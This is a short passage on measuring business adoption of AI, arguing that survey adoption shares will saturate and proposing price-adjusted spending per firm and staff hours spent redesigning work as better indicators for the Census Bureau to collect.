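The survey's advantage will shrink as adoption spreads. Once most firms answer yes, the share using AI can't rise much further, though firms may have barely started to reorganize. Spending per firm, adjusted for price, would then be a better measure of how deeply firms use AI, and organizational investment would better indicate what they are preparing to do next. The Census Bureau could collect data on organizational investment within weeks by asking firms how many staff hours they had spent redesigning work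 around AI. Managers' answers would be imprecise, but they would measure changes that current estimates of organizational capital leave out by assumption.
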